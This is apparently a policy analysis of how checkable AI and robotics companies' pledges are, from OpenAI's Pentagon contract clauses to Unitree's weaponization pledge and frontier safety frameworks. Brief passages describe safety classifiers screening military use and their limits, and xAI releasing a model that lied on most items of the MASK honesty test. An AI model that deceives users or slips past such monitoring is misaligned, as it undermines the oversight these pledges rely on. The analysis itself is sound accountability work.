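OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the designation. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a few clauses of the deal. Outsiders otherwise have only the redacted pages that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. The company also lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

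The clauses are narrower than the red lines. The second red line has no exceptions, but the matching clause only forbids the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

On a narrow reading, the clause applies only where a rule explicitly requires human control. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the clause might forbid very little. On a broad reading, a duty to exercise judgement is a duty to keep control. Suppose a commander approves a search area in the morning and OpenAI's model then picks targets there for a group of drones until evening. The commander has used judgement, but nobody controls the individual attacks, so the clause forbids this only on the broad reading.

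The surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". If *unconstrained* means "without any limits", the contract allows the monitoring once a single rule limits it. An agency could have the model search the phone location records of everyone in Chicago, as long as analysts logged each search. If the word means "without a warrant or a particular suspect", that search breaches the contract even if analysts log it.

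*Private information* has a similar problem. A location history that a data broker sells to anyone who pays is no longer private on a narrow reading, but it is on a broad one because it reveals things like visits to a doctor. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it had bought location data that included Americans' phones, and that it didn't think the ruling required a warrant for purchases.

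The clause also ended with "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and directives it had just listed. A government lawyer could therefore argue that monitoring was acceptable whenever those authorities allowed it.

### The amendment of 2 March 2026

Critics pointed out these gaps at once, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add two sentences. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the new language. Under the first sentence, as OpenAI published it, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second states how the Pentagon understands that limit and extends it to personal data the government buys.

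The new sentences are better than the original clause. They don't contain "mass" or "unconstrained", and they address the location records by mentioning purchased data. But OpenAI describes them as additions, so the older clause apparently remains in the contract. The new sentences also have qualifiers.

The ban opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", followed by the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the main law on wiretapping for intelligence. This opening can be read as background to a ban that stands by itself, or as a condition that limits the ban to what those laws already prohibit. Suppose the Pentagon legally buys the credit card records of a million Americans and asks the model which of them donated to a certain charity. The request would be banned under the first reading but allowed under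 the second. The sentence about purchased data favours the first reading, but it only explains "this limitation", so the same condition arguably applies to it.

*Intentionally* could mean that the user's purpose must be to surveil Americans, or only that the user must know it will happen. Suppose the model summarizes two million foreign phone calls a month, and one call in 50 has an American on the line.

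2,000,000 / 50 = 40,000 summaries of Americans' conversations a month

The monitoring of those Americans was unintended but predictable. The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the word could "swallow the prohibition". She suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or setting rules for what happens when the system produces them.

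The second sentence begins "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" instead of "this limitation prohibits". Readers could treat the sentence as a definition that binds both sides, or as a record of what the Pentagon thought in March 2026. The difference would matter if a new Pentagon lawyer decided in 2027 that looking someone up once is not "tracking" or "monitoring", since both words suggest following a person over time. If the sentence is a binding definition, the lawyer would have to show that it never covered such searches, but if it only records the Pentagon's understanding, the Pentagon could say that its understanding had changed.

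OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies like the National Security Agency (NSA) won't use its services without a "new agreement". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the requirement as "a follow-on modification to our contract", which sounds easier to arrange. Under either version, the NSA could still gain access through a new or modified contract. The Intercept (2026) noted that outsiders could not confirm the assurance because OpenAI had not released the contract.

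### How officials read "relevant" and "target"

The narrow readings may seem far-fetched, but American officials have relied on comparable ones for years at a time.

After 2001, a section of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain a court order for business records that were "relevant" to an authorized terrorism investigation. From 2006, the secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance accepted the government's argument that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, because the NSA needed the whole database to find the few calls that mattered. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Most people would take "relevant" more narrowly, to mean the records of suspects and their contacts.

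The wide reading stayed secret for seven years, until Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the law had never authorized the programme. Congress banned bulk collection under the law a month later, nine years after the wide reading began.

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, bars the government from intentionally *targeting* Americans or anyone inside the United States. But when the NSA targets a foreigner abroad, it also collects messages that Americans send that person. In 2011 the surveillance court put the total collected under Section 702 at more than 250 million internet communications a year. That year it also approved rules letting NSA analysts search the stored material for a particular American's name or email address. The FBI had similar powers and reported up to 3.4 million searches using Americans'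 details in 2021, though more than half concerned a single set of cyberattacks.

*Relevant* is better evidence than *targeting* that officials stretch words. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined both programmes in 2014. A majority found no adequate legal basis for the phone records programme, but the board thought Congress had authorized the core of the Section 702 programme. Legislators knew that monitoring foreigners would pick up some Americans. The word "targeting" was narrow from the start, and anyone who expected the ban on it to keep Americans' messages out of the database had misread it. *Intentionally*, in OpenAI's contract, may turn out to be similarly narrow.

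From 1982 to 2016, Pentagon rules treated electronic data as "collected" only after someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could store intercepted messages without having "collected" them.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responds to these worries mainly by pointing to its control over the system. It will run its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device itself. OpenAI also operates its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers that screen how people use the model. It says it keeps full discretion over the stack and can use it to verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop".

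OpenAI's remaining argument is that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so the Pentagon would have to meet the current standards even if those rules are later loosened. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms. OpenAI adds that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it.

OpenAI believes this gives more protection than Anthropic's original contract did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude, which supports part of that comparison. A company that runs the model in the cloud on its own terms should notice more of what the customer does with it.

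The cloud argument depends on what counts as a weapon. A model in a data centre can select targets and send the coordinates to a drone by radio. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon could run in the cloud.

The qualifying words that are hard for human readers to apply are also hard for safety systems to apply. A classifier can recognize a request to track a named senator, but it may not be able to tell which of two million callers are American, or whether the user intended to learn about those Americans.

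The claim about fixed law is hard to confirm from the published clauses. They give a full date only for Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023), in the sentence on testing weapons. The phrase "Department policy" in the sentence before has no date. The clauses cite the two surveillance laws by the year Congress passed them, but Congress has since amended both, and it added Section 702 to FISA 30 years after passing the original. Another part of the contract may settle whether later changes apply. The question could soon matter, because on 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. One of the order's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". If the new version requires less human judgement, OpenAI will need to show that the old one still governs its contract.

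All of these measures help OpenAI find out what the Pentagon is doing, but they don't help outsiders much because staff with clearances generally can't tell the public what they see on a classified network.

### Who interprets the contract

Tillipman thinks the main difference between the two companies' approaches is who has authority over what the words mean. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. OpenAI accepted limits that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. In practice, she writes, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment" of such limits. A company and the government may agree today about what the Fourth Amendment requires, but that agreement ends if the government changes its interpretation.

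OpenAI could object, but probably not in time. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government typically has to keep working and claim compensation afterwards, which can take months or years. The deal may instead be an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract outside the usual procurement rules. In that case, OpenAI has only the dispute procedures it negotiated, which it hasn't published.

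Ending the contract would also come too late to stop the use OpenAI objected to, and it may not be possible. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, officials would have used government powers to keep it until they had a replacement. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that Trump's June order also bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed.

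Tillipman thinks the safety stack is perhaps the most meaningful protection, because it could block a forbidden request before anyone acts on the answer. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and the published text doesn't settle whether the stack or the permission prevails if the stack blocks a lawful request. Altman told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." In his January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which points towards the permission prevailing.

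The D.C. Circuit's ruling has made the stack harder to rely on. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that this was enough to pose a supply chain risk. OpenAI's right to update its classifiers while the military is using the system looks like a more direct form of the same power. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argues in its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

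There is a serious case for letting the government interpret the terms. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company shouldn't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Its lawyer says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to people who answer to the public. Tillipman doesn't want companies to decide these questions either, but she would prefer that Congress and the courts do.

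If a leak showed that the Pentagon had used OpenAI's model on Americans' bank records, an outsider would have to prove that this was illegal before saying that anyone had broken the pledge. If the pledge simply banned analysing Americans' bank records, the leak alone would be enough to show a violation.

### Google's "should not"

Google ruled out weapons altogether in 2018, but in April 2026 it reached a deal with the Pentagon for classified work. Google has confirmed the deal and said that it gives the Pentagon access to its commercial models. It has also said that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The contract's wording is less certain because it comes from an anonymous source who spoke to the news site The Information, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

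According to that reporting, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* gives the fullest version of the limits. In that version, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" two purposes: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons, which include software that picks targets. The sentence then ends with the phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control".

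Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the first phrase has no legal force, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. It expresses Google's disapproval of such uses but doesn't make them a breach. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, the weak part is the word meant to impose the obligation. Google's "should not" may be only advice, while OpenAI's "shall not" is a prohibition even with its qualifiers.

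Another problem is that the oversight phrase comes after both surveillance and weapons, so it may apply to both. If it does, the Pentagon could carry out mass surveillance of Americans without going against even the advice, as long as someone suitable supervised it.

The reported contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The Next Web reports that Google can't see what people ask its models on networks cut off from the internet.

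| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published clauses | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Force of the wording** | "prohibited" | "shall not" | "should not" |
| **Standard for a breach** | Anthropic's own two bans | Mostly existing law and Pentagon policy | "Appropriate" oversight, undefined |
| **What the company can see** | Nothing directly | Use of its cloud system, according to OpenAI | Little or nothing on isolated networks |
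| **Safety filters on the military version** | Some training, but no power to intervene | OpenAI keeps control, by its own account | Google adjusts them on request |

Google seems to apply a stricter standard to some military work than the one in this contract. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that in February the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. Outsiders can't hold Google to the reviewers' standard because they don't know what it was.

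### "Fully autonomous" and "appropriate" oversight

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Just Security describes the Pentagon's scale as having three levels: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. These levels work reasonably well for sorting weapons but don't settle which ones a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons in these contracts would cover.

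| Weapon | Pentagon level | Is it "fully autonomous"? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches | Operator-supervised | Not if the sailor's power to stop it counts |
| A drone that circles for hours and attacks any enemy radar it detects | Autonomous | Probably, though a person chose the area and the type of target |
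| Software that picks targets, each of which an officer approves in 20 seconds | Semi-autonomous | No, though the officer approves 180 an hour |

The last row is the hardest to judge against a promise of "appropriate human oversight". A person approves every attack but has little time to check the software for mistakes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, told The Information that Google's phrase doesn't guarantee even that approval. He thinks oversight could count as "appropriate" without a human between the choice of target and the order to fire.

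The directive doesn't define "appropriate", because the right amount of judgement is supposed to vary with the weapon and the situation. That is sensible for a military that uses both naval guns and drones, but it means two officers could reach different verdicts on the same system while both following the policy.

Referring to the directive also doesn't add a ban to a pledge, because the directive contains none. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that it doesn't "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive requires testing, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also excludes unarmed platforms, so an unarmed scout drone that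 finds targets on its own and reports them to a gun crew may fall outside it.

Congress may write the same phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June 2026 that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't describe what that judgement would look like. The bill would make the requirement more binding but no more precise, and Abbott and colleagues treat these as separate qualities of a rule.

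A drafter can avoid both "fully" and "appropriate" by specifying the human act that has to take place:

> Our models will not select a person, vehicle or building for attack unless a named officer has approved that particular target. The system will record the officer's name, the evidence on the screen and the number of seconds the officer spent on it.

This covers the drones in the commander's search area and doesn't depend on what the law requires. It also produces logs from which an inspector could see that an officer spent 20 seconds on each target, though people would still argue about whether that was long enough. The logs would presumably be secret, so the inspector would need a clearance.

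Governments have had the same trouble defining autonomous weapons in UN talks. In 2018 China proposed limiting the term to weapons that have several features together, including being impossible to stop once started. A state could escape a ban using that definition by fitting an off switch. British military doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's broader intent, which no weapon could do. By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which covers some air defence guns that navies have used for decades. All three could support a ban on "autonomous weapons" while disagreeing widely about which weapons it covers.

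The talks have run in Geneva since 2014, and drafts from them have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording keeps the vague "appropriate" but adds control to judgement. If the United States accepted a binding version, OpenAI's clause about cases where law "requires human control" would refer to a clear rule. However, the United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures.

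## Who is bound and which act is refused

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each dealt directly with the Pentagon, so it was clear whom their terms bound. A public pledge is less clear about this, because the company making it may have a parent, subsidiaries and distributors, and its products may pass through several owners who have not made the pledge.

The verb in the pledge also determines what an outsider has to prove. Suppose a maker of four-legged robots doesn't want them to become weapons. It could refuse any of five acts.

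| Promise | Evidence of a breach | What the company may still do |
|---|---|---|
| We will not **build** armed robots | Designs, test footage or the robot itself | Sell unarmed robots with a bracket that fits a rifle |
| We will not **sell** robots to armed forces | A contract, invoice or procurement notice | Sell to a dealer who supplies an army |
| We will not **support** anyone who arms our robots | Repair records, emails, visits by engineers | Sell the robot and never ask about it again |
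| We will not **release** aiming software | A public download page | Give the software privately to one customer |
| We will not **allow** customers to arm our robots | Proof that the company knew and did nothing | Avoid finding out what customers do |

A sale usually leaves the best evidence, since governments often have to publish what they buy. A promise not to *allow* something is the hardest to check, though it sounds the strictest, because an outsider has to show what the company knew and what it could have done. The company may first hear about a use from a newspaper, as Microsoft did with its Israeli customer. In practice, the company is promising to take action to police its customers.

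### The robot makers' pledge

*General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* is ANYbotics' copy of an open letter that it published in October 2022 with Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company that sells cheap robot dogs. Crowe (2022) reports in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that people had been posting videos of guns strapped to commercial robots, including some made by the signatories.

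The companies promised not to "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to "support others to do so". Readers would agree that bolting a rifle to a robot weaponizes it, but they might disagree on whether *support* includes helping to mount the rifle, repairing the robot afterwards, or selling it to someone who obviously planned to arm it. Because the pledge covers only *general-purpose* robots, a signatory could also design a new robot purely for combat without breaking it.

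Only the six companies made the promise, and the letter doesn't mention parent companies, subsidiaries or resellers. Boston Dynamics, for example, belongs to Hyundai Motor Group, which has another affiliate that builds tanks.

The signatories asked others to promise more than they did. They called on everyone else in robotics to pledge not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons. *Enable* is much broader than *support*, because any robot with a flat back and an open software interface arguably enables someone to attach a gun. Kharon, a company that sells data on security risks, misquotes the signatories as promising not to "enable others", which would make a breach far easier to prove.

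The letter also says that the companies are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. "Existing" could mean the tanks and bomb disposal robots of 2022, in which case a robot dog with a rifle would be new and the pledge would apply to it. But arms manufacturers had already put guns on robot dogs from Ghost Robotics, an American company that didn't sign, so these might count as existing too. The letter could also be read as covering only private misuse, not use by governments. Its references to "untrustworthy people" and "makeshift efforts" support this reading, although the promise itself has no exception for armies.

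The signatories also promised to review their customers' intended applications "when possible". A company can clearly do this when a university orders ten robots in its own name, but hardly at all when a stranger buys one on Amazon. The letter doesn't specify what a review involves or require the company to record it. A reseller's customer may not even count as the maker's customer. Even a company that reviewed 90% of its sales would stop few determined buyers, because they could buy through the unreviewed 10%.

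### Armed Unitree robots

Unitree knew about the problem with resellers before it signed. In August 2022, a robot that looked like its Go1 model appeared in Russia with a rocket launcher on its back. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, the company blamed resellers, saying that it couldn't trace the robot and that its products were only for civilian use.

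In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodian troops. Unitree's name was visible on the robot, according to the NZ Herald. The company said it made its products for civilian use, took no part in deploying them for military purposes, and had no "contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties". Outsiders did not know how the army had obtained the robot, and Unitree was selling similar ones on Amazon.

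Kharon describes a Chinese military video from April 2025 that shows a rifle on a robot with the logo of Unitree's Go2, and a training exercise that July in which one Unitree robot carried a rifle and another launched a rocket. US Marines had also tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in November 2023.

These pictures prove that soldiers armed the robots, but not that Unitree helped. Purchase records come closer to proving that. Kharon examined Chinese procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 and found at least eight university customers with licences for classified defence work. One was North University of China, which has a long record of weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, it gave the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". A letter from the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also lists sales to North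 University and to Beihang University, another centre of military research.

Whether Unitree broke its promise depends on how one reads it.

| What the pledge requires of Unitree | Public evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Not to attach weapons itself | None |
| Not to help anyone it knows is arming a robot | None |
| Not to sell to a buyer whose stated purpose is weapons work | The North University purchase, if Unitree knew the purpose |
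| To review a customer's plans when it can | Unclear, because outsiders don't know what Unitree reviewed |
| Not to "enable" anyone to arm its robots (Kharon's wording) | Every armed Unitree robot, including the Marines' |

The first two readings are the most natural for the words *weaponize* and *support*, and nobody has shown that Unitree breached the pledge under either. The North University purchase is the strongest evidence against the company, but "weapon science" could mean a study of how a robot walks under a heavy load, and Unitree may never have seen the document. The purchase is better evidence that Unitree neglected its duty to review customers, since the buyer's specialty was publicly known.

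Unitree's 2024 reply is easier to test than its pledge because the reply is a statement of fact. If Unitree has no "business relationship with any military-related parties", it shouldn't have sold robots to a weapons research university, unless *military-related* means only the armed forces.

China introduced rules in March 2025 that restrict what people can publish about the military. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that Unitree couldn't legally disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots. Unitree didn't answer Kharon's questions, but an innocent company might also have stayed silent under these rules.

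Later accusations depend on less direct connections. In spring 2026 Kharon linked Unitree to the maker of an armed "robot wolf" because Unitree had developed a firefighting robot with a company that had a cooperation agreement with the wolf's maker. Such an indirect link is hard to call *support*. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies as a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". A company can contribute to a defence industry by selling unarmed robots to its laboratories, so the listing doesn't establish that Unitree broke the pledge.

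### IBM's "general purpose" software

A pledge not to build facial recognition is harder to verify than a pledge not to build a robot with a rifle, because outsiders may have nothing to see. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest step yet by a big technology company. IBM also said it would not condone certain uses of any company's technology, including mass surveillance and racial profiling.

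Three years later, IBM signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a national biometrics platform, Wilding revealed in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* gives the contract's corrected value as £54.7 million. Officials would use the platform for immigration control, passports and visas, and police investigations. UKAuthority also lists bail, police vetting and identifying victims.

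IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti told reporters that the company still didn't offer general-purpose facial recognition. According to TechSpot, he added that the platform isn't for mass surveillance and can't take in video, which a system usually needs to pick faces out of a crowd.

His defence works if "general purpose" describes how IBM sells the software, because a system built for one ministry isn't a standard product that anyone can order. If the phrase describes what the software can do, the defence is weaker, because the same face matching would serve visa officers, passport clerks and detectives. The pledge doesn't make clear which meaning applies. It was also written in the present tense about what IBM was offering in 2020, so readers can infer little from it about 2023.

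IBM could have used a more precise category, one-to-many matching, in which a system compares a face with every photo in a database. One-to-one systems compare it with a single stored photo, for instance to check that a traveller matches their passport. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the Home Office platform would use one-to-many matching, and that in September 2020 IBM called such systems the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". Critics said such matching violated IBM's commitments, but IBM had never promised not to sell it. If it had, an engineer with the contract's technical annex could have established a breach without discussing what "general purpose" means.

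### Amazon and the FBI

Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on "police use of Amazon’s facial-recognition technology". It made an exception for organizations that find missing children and victims of human trafficking, and in May 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely without giving a reason, according to Computer Weekly.

In January 2024, the US Justice Department's public list of its AI projects included an FBI project that used Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the project was in its "initiation" phase. Its stated aim was to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images the FBI had lawfully obtained, according to WinBuzzer (2024). FedScoop asked whether the FBI had access to Rekognition's facial recognition features, but neither Amazon nor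 the department clarified this.

The entry proves the FBI had plans for the product, but it doesn't prove a breach. Rekognition can look for a gun in a photograph without identifying the person holding it. If the moratorium covers only face matching, the project as described is allowed, but if it covers any software that includes face matching, the project is forbidden once the FBI starts using the software. People could also dispute whether the FBI is "police", though most would assume it is.

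S.T.O.P., an American campaign group against surveillance, accused Amazon of breaking a moratorium on *sales* of biometric AI software to *law enforcement*. Amazon had promised only to stop the police from *using* one technology. S.T.O.P. restated the pledge in stronger terms than the company had used, as Kharon did when it misquoted the robot makers. A company can benefit from such misreadings because the public gives it credit for a broader promise than its lawyers have to defend.

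A ban on use requires Amazon to know which features each police customer switches on. Amazon could make compliance observable by disabling face matching on all police accounts and letting an auditor inspect the settings. The exception for rescue organizations would remain. If a detective asks one of them to search for a face, the organization is the user, but the police get the result.

### Banning a customer or banning a harm

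OpenAI's usage policy went from naming a kind of customer to naming a harm. Until 10 January 2024 the policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) wrote that this wording would seemingly rule out any official use by the Pentagon. Read strictly, the ban may have been narrower, because "military and warfare" was listed as an example of physically dangerous activity. A lawyer could have argued that it never covered an army's payroll.

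OpenAI's new policy dropped the words "military and warfare". It prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, a company spokesman, said OpenAI wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. He would not comment on whether the rule against harm prohibited military use in general, The Decoder reported.

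OpenAI also said the change would bring clarity and allow discussion of acceptable projects, according to Verdict. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* noted that the company was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo pointed out that the military could now use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data or to write code. According to Fortune (2024), news came out within a week of the change that OpenAI was working on software for the Pentagon.

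There is a good argument for OpenAI's change. A ban on military customers keeps software from army hospitals and from people who defend power stations against hackers, but does not cover a violent militia or a private security firm. A ban on harm targets what people object to, but it is much harder to check from outside, as four invented procurement records show.

| Record | "We will not supply armed forces" | "Nobody may use our models to harm people" |
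|---|---|---|
| An army hospital buys software to summarize patients' notes | Breach | Probably no breach |
| An army buys "data analysis services" | Breach | The record doesn't show |
| A dealer buys 5,000 licences and passes them to a navy | No visible breach, unless the dealer's records are public too | The record doesn't show |
| A security firm buys software to analyze video | No breach | The record doesn't show |

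An outsider can usually check the customer ban from the buyer's name alone, but to check the harm ban they would need to know what the buyer did with the software and whether anyone got hurt. Procurement records have gaps even for the customer ban, because governments keep some purchases secret. Extending the ban to contractors and resellers would help more if they also had to disclose their own military sales.

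A limit on customers can be testable without being cautious. Jiren Parikh, then chief executive of Ghost Robotics, said that his company didn't tell government customers how to use its robots but sold only to the United States and its allies. An outsider with good export records could check that limit more easily than the robot makers' pledge, but the limit doesn't rule out arming the robots.

Like any product policy, both versions of OpenAI's policy bound customers, so OpenAI's own engineers could arguably have written software for an army without breaking either one.

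### When a model counts as released

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model led to a dispute in 2025 over the word *release*, even though it looks like the easiest of the five verbs to check, because anyone can see whether a product is available. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, Google had promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped to test them (Fortune, 2025). This promise to act also implied a refusal to release a powerful model without an account of its safety.

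Google made the model available to everyone for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. In April, Fortune wrote that this broke promises Google had made at the summit and to the White House. A timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, records Google's explanation. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, the document in which Google reports on safety, because the company considered the model an "experimental" release.

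The card came out on 16 April with a version Google called a preview. It was 22 days late if release means the first day the public can use a model, but on time if experimental versions don't count. The dates were public and undisputed, so the disagreement was entirely about the wording.

PauseAI (2025) published an open letter in August in which 60 British lawmakers rejected Google's distinction. They argued that a model that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". That seems right, since a dangerous answer is just as dangerous when it comes from an experimental model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The campaigners' case also had a weakness, because PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accused Google of violating the "spirit" of the commitment on testing by reporting late. According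 to TIME, the lawmakers asked for a specific timetable for future reports, which would have made arguments about spirit unnecessary.

The part of the promise about outside testers was harder for the public to check. The first model card didn't mention any, and on 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. In August its spokesperson said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had run safety checks on the model "as part of our development process". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March, though readers might have assumed from the spokesperson's wording that the checks came before the release.

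A company could avoid the argument about labels by defining release as the first day anyone other than its staff and contracted testers can use a model, and by promising to publish the safety report and the testers' names that day. Journalists could then check compliance by comparing the dates. They still couldn't check what happened before release, and a company that built a dangerous model and used it only internally would never trigger the promise.

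## Conditional pledges and later changes to the text

Some pledges cover models that the company never releases. A frontier safety framework typically contains promises such as "if a model reaches this level, we will not release it, or will stop training it, until we have these safeguards". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

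A conditional pledge is a refusal that applies only if a model reaches a specified level. To check one, an outsider has to know whether the model reached that level (the trigger), whether the company then held back or installed the required safeguards (the consequence), and which version of the text applied at the time. A release alone doesn't show whether the company kept its pledge, because the pledge allows it to release any model below the trigger.

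OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI defines these levels, tests its own models against them and decides whether they have been reached. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and other evidence and recommends a decision, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

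OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has made an announcement, but they would need both companies' records to compare the safeguards.

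### Triggers that outsiders can see

In August 2025, xAI made a pledge that anyone could check: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

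In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit with general criteria for judging whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found no public explanation of the change. Outsiders could catch xAI exceeding the old limit, but they have no comparable way to check the new criteria.

Outsiders also can't use a public score to check a pledge if they don't know which model produced it. Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done some further evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate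 model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but only Google can confirm this.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report on a new model that writes software and can work through long tasks by itself. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. Outsiders didn't have to prove that the model had met the trigger, because OpenAI had conceded it.

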